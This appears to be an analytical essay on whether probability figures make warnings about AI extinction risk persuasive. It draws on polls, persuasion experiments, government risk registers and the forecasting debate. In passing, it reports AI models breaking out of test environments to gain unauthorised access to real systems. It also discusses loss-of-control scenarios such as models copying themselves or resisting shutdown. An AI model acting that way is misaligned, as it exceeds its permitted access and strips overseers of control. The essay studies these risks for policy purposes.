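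A number can also show why a small risk deserves attention. Gowers had never taken extinction from AI very seriously, but agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety and began reading about the subject. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026), published on 16 October, points out that if mathematicians could reduce the probability by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That argument still works for someone who thinks Hubinger's 10% is far too high. But an invitation from a colleague, not anybody's estimate, prompted Gowers to think harder about the risk.

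### What the September polls measured

Two national polls followed, and both found a lot of concern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

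| Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Very concerned | 38% |
| Somewhat concerned | 35% |
| Not so concerned | 14% |
| Not concerned at all | 11% |

Of the respondents, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so by themselves (33%), although Coxon and Hubinger had talked mainly about systems that escape human control.

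The poll can't establish that Hubinger's number or Coxon's thread led 73% of people to be very or somewhat concerned. "Could potentially" is even weaker than "could", and a person who thought the chance was one in a thousand might reasonably be very concerned. The 73% also isn't comparable with the 61% who agreed in May 2023 that AI threatens humanity's future, because Reuters and Ipsos had asked people whether they agreed with a claim, not how worried they were.

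Quinnipiac did repeat one question from an earlier poll. In September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, little changed from March. A summer of AI hacking incidents and the most widely seen extinction warning so far had apparently made little difference. But the question was about daily life, and someone could become much more afraid of extinction while still finding a chatbot useful at work.

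Even a survey taken on the afternoon of 8 September and repeated a week later with the same wording could not have isolated the effect of the number, because everyone who heard about the episode in between could have heard Coxon's words, Hubinger's estimate and the admission that Anthropic had no plan, all at once.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which also complicates Shendruk's point that reputation gives such figures their influence. If the public had judged Hubinger's estimate only by his employer's reputation, it should have had little influence. Perhaps people trust employees more than executives, especially when an employee says something that seems to harm the company.

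### Why Coxon's thread and not Leike's?

Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's by 13 September. The probability in Coxon's post is one possible reason, but several other things had changed since 2024.

Coxon's position as an insider doesn't by itself explain much about how far his warning spread. Leike was also an insider, and more senior, while Coxon had barely started at Anthropic. But Coxon could prove that he wasn't advertising the company, because he had given up his shares, and colleagues still at Anthropic then confirmed what he said. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called his account "broadly accurate". This kind of public confirmation was new. Hubinger's confirmation, "Jacob is correct", may have mattered more than his estimate of "more than 10%", but their effects can't be separated because he gave both in the same post.

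The summer's security incidents had also made the danger easier to imagine. About a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Members of the public who rejected the extinction statement in 2023 had asked how a computer program could harm anyone without a body. By September 2026 they had at least part of an answer. Lambert compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and said the hacks and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had since dried the ground out.

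Lichtenberg emphasized opposition to data centres more. Public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think it was good to build data centres rapidly, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. People who already resented the AI companies for raising their bills may have been quick to share an insider's accusation that the companies were gambling with their lives.

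The July letter counts against both of these explanations. It came after opinion on data centres had shifted and two OpenAI models had escaped, and more than a thousand insiders signed it, but it drew much less attention than one resignation. As far as the reports show, it didn't include a number, which fits the view that numbers help. But its request for tools for "deliberately pacing" development was also far duller than "kill us all", and a policy letter is less dramatic than a young man giving up his shares. The wording and the story could therefore explain the difference even if Hubinger's 10% had no effect.

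Publicity may also have helped the thread spread. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher with a high estimate of the risk, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspected that Coxon had also asked AI safety groups to share the thread. He considered this normal practice, not a conspiracy, and thought nobody involved had expected such success.

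Finally, luck may have played a part. Lichtenberg drew on the availability cascade, an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible when they keep encountering it, so they repeat it, and others then encounter it more often. A related process, the information cascade, can start even among people who are reasoning sensibly. Suppose people decide one after another whether to take a warning seriously, and each has only a weak hunch. If the first two take it seriously, a third person whose own hunch is against it may reasonably conclude that two hunches outweigh one and go along. The fourth person then sees three people in agreement, even though the third added no new information.

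Small accidents early in a cascade can make an enormous difference to its final size. Two nearly identical posts might get 1 million and 100 million views because an account with many followers shared one of them early. Cascades can amplify true claims as easily as false ones, as Lichtenberg pointed out, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. It is also poor evidence about which feature of the thread made it spread. A short, quotable figure might help start a cascade, but so might a phrase like "gambling with our lives".

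### Famous warnings and forgotten ones

The table sorts the main cases by whether they gave a probability and how far they spread. "Wide" means that a warning became a leading story in the general press. This cutoff is arbitrary, since 6.1 million views is also a large audience for a post on X. The group letters are hard to place because signatures and views measure different things.

| | Wide reach | Narrower reach |
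|---|---|---|
| Probability | The 2023 New York Times essay (half of researchers, at least 10%); Hubinger's reply (more than 10%) | Legg in 2011 ("maybe 5%, maybe 50%"); Carlsmith's report (5%, later more than 10%); Amodei in 2025 (25%) |
| No probability | Pause letter; extinction statement; Coxon's thread, until Hubinger replied | Leike's and Sharma's resignation posts; the July 2026 employee letter; the Royal Society letter |

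Each of the four cells contains at least one warning. The two 2023 statements show that a warning can spread widely without a number, and the estimates from Legg, Carlsmith and Amodei show that a number doesn't guarantee a wide audience. Amodei's is the strongest example. He runs Anthropic, and he told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". His estimate was higher than Hubinger's minimum and he was far better known, yet according to Axios, millions of people discovered only in September 2026 that AI researchers calculated such odds. However, "really, really badly" is vaguer than "kill all humans", and Amodei gave no deadline in the version that Axios repeated. His estimate may have attracted less attention because of the outcome it described, rather than because people are indifferent to numbers.

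The table can't show whether numbers help, because it mostly includes warnings that somebody remembered. Lichtenberg compared Coxon's resignation with at least four earlier exits and mass statements, all notable enough to come to mind. A researcher who resigned in 2025 with a long post that 3,000 people read would be missing from any such list, and so would most people who have given their p(doom) on a podcast. Without the warnings that failed, nobody can calculate how often each kind succeeds.

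An invented example shows how misleading the famous cases could be.

| | Warnings published | Became famous | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a probability | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Without a probability | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

In this invented example, warnings with a number would be four times as likely to succeed as those without. Somebody who looked only at the famous warnings would find ten without a probability and four with one, and might wrongly conclude that campaigners should leave numbers out. With different figures, the famous cases could equally make numbers look more useful than they are.

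A researcher could avoid this problem by starting from a complete list, such as every public resignation over safety from an AI company since 2023, and recording whether each included a probability and how many views it got. The list would probably be short, and one case as extreme as Coxon's would dominate any average. People who gave a number might also be more worried, more senior or more used to talking to other AI researchers than those who didn't, and any of these differences could affect how far their warnings spread.

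## What do experiments show about numbers and words in warnings?

An experiment can isolate the effect of a number, which comparing famous warnings cannot do. Researchers could randomly assign some people to read "AI could cause human extinction" and others to read the same sentence followed by "experts put the chance at 10%". If the two groups then answered later questions very differently, the number would almost certainly be the reason.

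No published experiment appears to have compared numbers with words in warnings about AI risk. The existing experiments on AI risk tested whole articles, headlines or arguments. Direct comparisons of numbers and words come from other subjects, mainly climate change, medicine, official statistics and national security, and some of their results apply to AI better than others. What the researchers measured also matters, because a number might make a danger seem greater without making anyone trust the person who gave it, act on the warning or share it.

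### Experiments on AI warnings

The largest experiments tested news headlines. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments, mostly in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would vary.

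The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. On a ten-point version of the question in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this was not statistically reliable after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone who had just learned that AI might be able to cause extinction could give a higher rating without thinking extinction more likely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and asked about capability, likelihood and impact separately in the third experiment.

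The experiments mainly tested the objection, often raised in 2023, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the third did not reproduce this result. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read. The experiments do not isolate the effect of stating a probability, because no two groups differed only in whether their headlines contained one.

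Longer texts can change opinions too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms of AI. Afterward, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. The evidence on testing was weaker, partly because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after. It was unclear whether participants had become more worried about losing control of AI.

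The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it in human terms, such as by referring to how models "think". This wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Hou and colleagues concluded that readers may be more sensitive to the substance of a text than to its language. But a probability adds information as well as changing the language, so it might still have an effect.

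AI Impacts, which surveyed the AI researchers, came closest to testing an expert probability on the public. In an informal poll described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. One argument appealed to expert opinion. AI Impacts gives a version of it in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, claiming that typical members of the groups best placed to judge, such as AI researchers and forecasters, often put "substantial credence (e.g. 0.4% to 5%)" on such an outcome.

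Overall, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument for raising estimates, worse even than a control argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants had begun with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, and a commenter on the results suggested that many of them may have moved down towards the experts' lower figure.

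If that explanation is right, the probability weakened the argument. But each argument had only about 45 readers, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. The poll also didn't test the appeal to expert opinion without the figure. AI Impacts called the poll "small and scrappy" and found many responses confusing. For example, one participant rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

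The music argument also shows why studies without a control group are hard to interpret. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, tested media coverage of AI in ten surveys of 50 people each. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* explains that the researchers counted an item as effective for anyone who gave a higher probability of extinction after seeing it than before. Some participants would probably have given a higher probability even after reading about music.

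The Harvard study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, has the same weakness. Its 89 participants sat through a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session, and any of these could have changed their minds. Afterward, 60% of attendees who knew little about the subject gave a higher probability than before, and none gave a lower one. Among self-described experts, 20% gave a lower probability and none a higher one.

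### Counting experts and estimating a danger

The best evidence in favour of numbers comes from climate research. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (2015), Myers, Maibach and colleagues showed 1,116 American adults a mock news page carrying an advertisement. In most versions, a large scientific society stated how many climate scientists had concluded that humans are changing the climate. Four versions gave a number, such as "97%" or "more than 9 out of 10", and one used the phrase "an overwhelming majority". A control group saw an advertisement for a mobile phone. Everyone then estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agreed, without being able to look back at the page.

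| Advertisement | Average estimate of agreement | Average confidence in the estimate (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | 63% | 49 |
| "An overwhelming majority" | 62% | 46 |
| "97.5%" | 78% | 68 |

The phrase was no better than the phone advertisement. On average, people who saw one of the four numbers gave estimates about 13 percentage points higher than people who saw the phrase, and were about 20 points more confident. Liberals and conservatives raised their estimates by similar amounts.

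Memory may explain some of this advantage. A person who reads "97%" and is then asked for a percentage can repeat it, whereas a person who reads "an overwhelming majority" has to come up with one. Myers and colleagues also noted that their more precise numbers tended to be larger, so they could not tell whether precision or size had produced the effect.

The result transfers poorly to p(doom), because a consensus percentage measures how many experts agree, while p(doom) is a judgement about how likely an event is. A 97% consensus means that hardly any scientists disagree, but an expert whose p(doom) is 10% thinks AI will probably not cause a catastrophe. Anyone can check a consensus figure by surveying the scientists again, but nobody can check a 10% estimate of extinction this way, because extinction will happen once or not at all and either outcome is consistent with the estimate.

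An average of experts' p(doom) estimates doesn't show whether they agree. An average of 50% could mean that every expert said 50%, or that half were nearly certain of disaster and the other half thought it practically impossible. LeCun's estimate is effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, another AI researcher, has given 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*.

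The climate experiment is more relevant to a count of worried experts, which the extinction statement resembled. Its list of names showed that many experts took the danger seriously, but it didn't give a percentage. Adding one would have helped only if it was higher than readers expected. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, people who read that scientists largely agreed raised their average estimate of agreement from about 79% to 92%, while those who read that agreement was relatively low cut theirs from 79% to 67%. In the 2023 survey, about 38% of AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which might reassure a reader who had assumed that most experts were that worried.

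Changing people's idea of what experts think also doesn't make them much more worried. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment on 10,527 people, some of whom read that scientists agree that human-caused climate change is real. If you randomly picked one person who had read this and one who hadn't, the first would estimate the level of agreement more accurately about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For worry, the figure is about 51%, which is too close to 50% to be sure that the message had any effect. Adding to the message that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

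The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change attaches a numerical meaning to each of its probability words. Myers and colleagues report that Budescu and colleagues found people widely misunderstood these words even with the definitions in front of them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) tried defining such words according to how people actually use them. Readers understood these definitions better than those of the climate panel, the US National Intelligence Council or British defence intelligence.

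These findings apply fairly well to AI, because readers can misinterpret "unlikely" whether or not anyone can measure the probability of the event. They are a good reason to put a number beside words like "unlikely" that express a degree of probability. They are less relevant to the two 2023 statements, because "can" and "risk" don't indicate a particular probability for readers to misjudge.

### How 10% can alarm one reader and reassure another

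A probability can raise or lower a reader's estimate, depending on what they believed before. Suppose two people read that an expert puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10%. One had assumed 1% and the other 40%. If each trusts the expert about as much as their own judgement, and so moves halfway towards the expert's figure, the first person's estimate rises to 5.5% and the second's falls to 25%.

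| | Reader who assumed 1% | Reader who assumed 40% | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1% | 40% | 20.5% |
| After reading "10%" | 5.5% | 25% | 15.25% |
| Change | Up 4.5 points | Down 15 points | Down 5.25 points |

The number alarms the first reader, whose estimate is now more than five times as high, and reassures the second. Their average estimate falls, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the warning had backfired.

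A campaigner might disagree, because the two readers' support depends on their thresholds as well as their estimates. If both would support strict regulation of AI once the chance of extinction reached 5%, seeing the number would make the first reader a supporter, and the second would remain one. If both had a threshold of 30%, the second would stop supporting regulation and the first would still not support it. With a threshold of 10%, neither would change position. The number could therefore increase support for regulation while making people less worried on average.

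A warning without a number gives the second reader no lower figure to move towards. "AI could cause human extinction" is compatible with this reader's estimate of 40%, so they can take it as confirmation. The first reader already thought extinction was possible and may see no reason to revise their estimate of 1%.

Halfway is an arbitrary choice, and the two readers might not move by the same fraction. If the first reader ignored the figure because they thought the expert was a crank, the figure would only reassure people. It would only alarm people if the expert worked for an AI company and the second reader ignored the figure, suspecting the expert of playing down the danger.

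Some evidence for this pattern comes from medicine. Women in a study of breast cancer guessed, on average, that their lifetime risk was 46%, when the true average was 13%. Myers and colleagues report that, compared with women who hadn't guessed, those who guessed before learning the true figure regarded 13% as low and felt relieved, because they had something to compare it with. In a second climate experiment by Myers and colleagues, with 809 participants, people who first guessed how many scientists agreed gave final estimates about seven percentage points higher than people who hadn't. Asking for a guess seems to strengthen the number's effect, whether the number raises estimates of the climate consensus or lowers the perceived risk of breast cancer.

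Women had good reason to accept the 13%, because researchers can count how many women develop breast cancer. No such records exist for human extinction, so readers would probably revise their own estimates less than the women did. Whether they revise them up or down should still depend on what they believed before.

It is hard to say which kind of reader is more common. The estimates Americans gave Rethink Priorities were most often around 1%, but the median was about 15%. If people meant these estimates, a figure of 10% would alarm a large group and reassure at least half the public. However, their answers depended partly on the format of the question, so many may not have meant them.

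People can also compare a probability with the risk they are willing to accept. In September 2026, Axios wrote that people outside the AI companies increasingly heard such warnings as a safety alarm, not a thought experiment. A reader who lowered their estimate from 40% to 25% after Hubinger's remark could still be furious that Hubinger's employer was carrying on despite a risk it put at 10%. An experiment that asked participants only for their estimates would not measure this reaction.

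### Trust in the number and in its source

Anyone who gives a probability of extinction has to admit that it is very uncertain, and campaigners may fear that this will make them less credible. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested how admitting uncertainty affects trust in ordinary statistics. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. All the texts gave a best estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some added a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others added that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

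Admitting uncertainty in words reduced trust much more than giving a range did. The average trust rating was 4.52 for the best estimate alone, 4.31 with a range (not significantly lower) and 3.51 with the admission in words. Van der Bles and colleagues combined this experiment with three similar ones, for a total of 4,249 participants, and found that a range slightly reduced trust in the figure and had practically no effect on trust in the people who produced it. Words reduced trust in the figure by more than three times as much, and also slightly reduced trust in its producers.

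*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports two later studies, which again found that people trusted information less when it came with an unquantified admission of uncertainty than when it came with a range. But the admission reduced trust in the source in only one of the studies.

In another experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, participants read about a fall in unemployment. Giving a very wide range, from 17,000 to 215,000, beside the estimate of 116,000 didn't significantly reduce their trust, but giving the range alone did. Leike's "between 10% and 90%" had no best estimate, so it may have reduced trust more than the same range with one would have.

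People reacted similarly outside an online survey. In a study by Van der Bles and colleagues, the BBC News website randomly showed readers different versions of an article on unemployment. Among the 1,531 who answered questions about it, those who saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1% considered the figure less certain, but did not trust it or the statisticians any less.

These experiments suggest that someone who has already decided to put an AI risk at "10%" would probably lose less trust by adding "somewhere between 3% and 25%" than by adding that nobody really knows. They do not show that people distrust warnings without numbers, because every participant saw a number and only the description of its uncertainty varied. The extinction statement gave no figure whose uncertainty could be described. There is little evidence comparing warnings with and without numbers, although Myers and colleagues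 cite a medical study in which people trusted numerical descriptions of risk more than verbal ones.

A range for unemployment also has a firmer basis than a range for the probability of extinction. Statisticians calculate the unemployment range from how many people they surveyed and how they chose them, and van der Bles and colleagues distinguished uncertainty about such facts from uncertainty about the future. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts often have to guess the probability of an AI catastrophe because there is so little evidence. A range around such a guess expresses the expert's doubts, but no sample or calculation determines how wide it should be. Readers who realised this might trust it less than a statistical range. Others might trust it too much, as Gold feared when he criticised Hubinger's figure. None of these trust experiments tested whether people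 mistake an opinion for a measurement.

### Willingness to act, and sharing

A change in belief may not lead to action. In the 27-country experiment, learning about the scientific consensus did not directly increase support for public action on climate change. If including a probability in a warning affected support for AI regulation as little as the consensus message affected worry, an experiment would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment had only 4,800 participants in total. They also measured support for a petition on responsible AI development, but the results they discuss in their article are about beliefs.

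The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues was more directly about action. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked participants to pick the most and least compelling of four at a time. Existential risk was the weakest theme overall, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The theme of a message mattered more than its style. For the two most effective themes, jobs and children, describing a concrete risk worked better than appealing to a consensus.

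This is a reason not to expect much from a number, since a probability of extinction would still be a message about extinction. However, the method only ranks messages against one another, so existential risk could come last and still persuade people to act. Participants also didn't have to sign or write anything, and many people who pick a message as compelling will never contact their representative.

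In medicine, numbers can make people less cautious. Myers and colleagues cite research in which patients given numbers for a drug's side effects understood the risks better than those given verbal descriptions, and were more willing to take the drug. The patients who read the words probably imagined a risk higher than the true figure. Doctors would usually regard this as a success, but a campaigner against the drug would not. Similarly, a reader who took "risk of extinction" to mean near-certain doom might worry less if they learned that the signatories meant 5%.

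In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) studied how national security officials respond when a probability comes as a number instead of a vague phrase. Officials who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. Critics of numbers had feared that false precision would make decision makers reckless.

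Caution could lead an official to support or oppose a moratorium on AI development. Continuing is risky if AI might cause extinction, but a moratorium could also look risky to someone worried about falling behind another country. Someone who wants more information has more reason to set up an institute to test new models than to pause development immediately. The officials were also professionals making a decision, so their reactions may be a poor guide to how the public would respond to a percentage in the news.

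Officials became more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities as numbers, especially those who were worst at it. This is a reason to be wary of asking every signatory or politician for a p(doom). Training may help correct this. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, reports that just two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. But improvement can be measured only on questions with known answers, and nobody can score a person's past estimates of human extinction to see whether they tend to be too high.

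None of these experiments measured whether people share a warning more when it contains a number. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because a warning that slightly alarms each reader but nobody passes on will reach far fewer people than Coxon's did. What makes people share a warning may also differ from what persuades them. Headline writers preferred Coxon's "gambling with our lives" to Hubinger's "more than 10%", but they were choosing between a vivid phrase and a bare figure, and no experiment has tested the two together. In the BBC experiment, a news site randomly varied a single number in a live article. The same method would work for a warning about AI, and the site could count how often readers shared each version.

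## Do officials and specialists need probabilities that the public does not?

A warning that millions of people share may persuade a government to look into a danger. Officials then have to decide how much to spend on it and which other dangers will get less money. They may therefore need to know how likely AI is to cause extinction, even if the public only needs to hear that it might. Governments use probabilities for many other risks, but they have mostly managed without them for AI.

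### How the UK government scores risks

The UK government publishes a list of the most serious risks to the country, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the method. Officials score each risk's impact from 1 to 5, based on harms such as deaths, economic costs and the loss of essential services. They also score each risk's likelihood, and each likelihood score stands for a range of probabilities.

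| Likelihood score | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. They estimate its probability over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for malicious risks such as cyber attacks, because these threats change faster. Panels of outside experts then challenge the results.

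The common scale lets planners compare very different dangers. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A national power cut would also be catastrophic, but officials consider it less likely. If they had written only that both "could" happen, a hospital with money to prepare for one of them would have had little basis for choosing between them. The probabilities are rough, with the top of each middle range five times the bottom, but they are precise enough for this comparison.

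The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that an earlier edition of the register used a scale from British intelligence on which 5–25% counts as "highly unlikely". The 2026 guide describes the same range as "High". Both descriptions are reasonable, because a 10% chance is low for most purposes but high for a catastrophe. However, readers who saw only the words could not tell that they referred to the same range.

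AI has no score of its own on this scale. The government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and covers it separately in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. Officials considered probabilistic assessments "less effective" for such problems and used scenarios and workshops instead. The four pages on AI cover biased decisions, fraud, job losses, cyber attacks and the design of biological weapons. They contain no probabilities and nothing about AI escaping human control.

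The government's reasoning applies better to job losses than to extinction. Automation is already under way and will probably spread gradually, so there is little point in asking whether it will happen. But an AI system escaping human control and attacking essential services would be a sudden emergency, and officials could in principle score its likelihood as they do for a pandemic.

In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) pointed to the chronic risks document and to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include loss of control. Jarvis did not say whether the department's officials had given loss of control a probability.

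### Why the International AI Safety Report gives no figure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives governments a shared source of scientific advice on AI. Bengio chaired the report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. One of its aims is to help institutions act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of each risk.

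Its section on loss of control gives no probability. The experts define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. They write that opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some researchers find it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the worst outcomes include human extinction.

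The experts attributed this disagreement to three uncertainties: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people, and where people will deploy them. An overall probability would require estimates of all three, much as Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises. The experts thought the evidence was too limited for this. They could not reliably predict the behaviour of more powerful systems from that of today's, and they noted a lack of detailed work on how a loss of control might happen.

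They also found it difficult to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before mandatory safeguards are justified. A law that requires safeguards has to specify which models it covers, so the missing probability has practical consequences.

The writing team may also have had a diplomatic reason to leave out a probability, since a figure like Bengio's own 20% would have been hard to defend to reviewers from so many countries. This is a guess, because the team had full discretion over the content. The team did use numbers elsewhere. It reported, for example, that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is the kind of figure researchers can check against new models within a year.

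Some decisions can rest on what AI systems are able to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests assessing loss of control more concretely by tracking abilities that would have to come first, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without help or resist shutdown. A company could then promise to restrict access to any model that can copy itself to new servers. People with very different estimates of p(doom) could agree to this rule.

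They would still have to agree on which abilities should trigger restrictions. A cautious company might restrict a model that copies itself once in a laboratory, while another might wait until a model does so reliably on the open internet. The choice depends partly on how likely each company thinks disaster is at that point, so a rule based on abilities reduces the need for a probability but doesn't remove it.

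### The case against using probabilities in policy

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think governments are right to do without such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the political principle that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify this to them. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly because a forecaster put the existential risk at 10%, it must be able to explain where the 10% came from. They consider three possible explanations and reject them all.

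A forecaster could argue inductively, from past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Extinction caused by AI has no close precedent. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use any of these to judge whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

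Deductive estimates come from a theory of how something works. Asteroids are the best example among threats of extinction. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, researchers have tried to estimate how much computation it would take to match a human brain. Even from a correct estimate, they could not tell whether people could control the resulting system.

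That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on a forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the same kind of speculation that anyone might engage in.

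Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even forecasters with the best records may habitually exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both always know the true probability of an event. F reports it exactly, but G never gives a probability below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G's estimate is wrong for only one event in a hundred, and never by more than a percentage point.

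To estimate how many forecasts it would take to notice F's lead, let *ε* be G's minimum of 0.01. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, F's average lead is around *ε*², or one ten-thousandth of a point. With *N* forecasts, luck changes the average by about √(0.1/*N*). Luck becomes smaller than the lead only when *N* approaches 1/*ε*⁴, or a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the number needed is around 1/*ε*⁶, or a trillion.

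The calculation is correct for overall scores, but G's error is easier to detect by counting how many of the events happen. If G is right, about 100 of the 10,000 events to which G gave 1% should happen. In this example only about 50 would, and luck would almost never produce so large a difference. But few people make 10,000 forecasts about such unlikely events, and even someone who did and passed this test would only have shown skill at forecasting rare events of a familiar kind.

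Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. The logarithmic score also gives unsure forecasters a reason to choose the upper end of their range, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

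They do think governments could use some forecasts, such as predictions about AI's performance on realistic tasks or its effect on jobs, because forecasters can build up a record on such questions. On extinction, they recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development.

### What a rough number is still good for

The last recommendation is the weakest part of the argument. One reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or likely to increase the risk, as they claim. The reader agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is tiny, but asked whether they should also do some good if it is large.

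Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a view about how governments should act when they don't know the odds. Someone who cares more about preventing disaster could put the burden on the developers, as the pause letter did.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She pointed out that everyone who discusses the future makes forecasts, including Narayanan and Kapoor when they call a risk "negligible". Avoiding numbers only makes it harder to see what they mean and where others disagree.

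In Hickman's example, one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyber attack shut down the US power grid for a day. But the first gives such an attack a 1% chance and the second gives it 80%, so only the first would be shocked. By comparing these estimates, they can see that they disagree about the next few years as well as about extinction.

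Hickman's example contains a mistake. The first person's estimate rises to one in a thousand after the attack. But a 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, already makes the overall chance of extinction one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's starting estimate. To be consistent, the estimate could rise to at most one in 10,000. The mistake somewhat supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had gone from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely".

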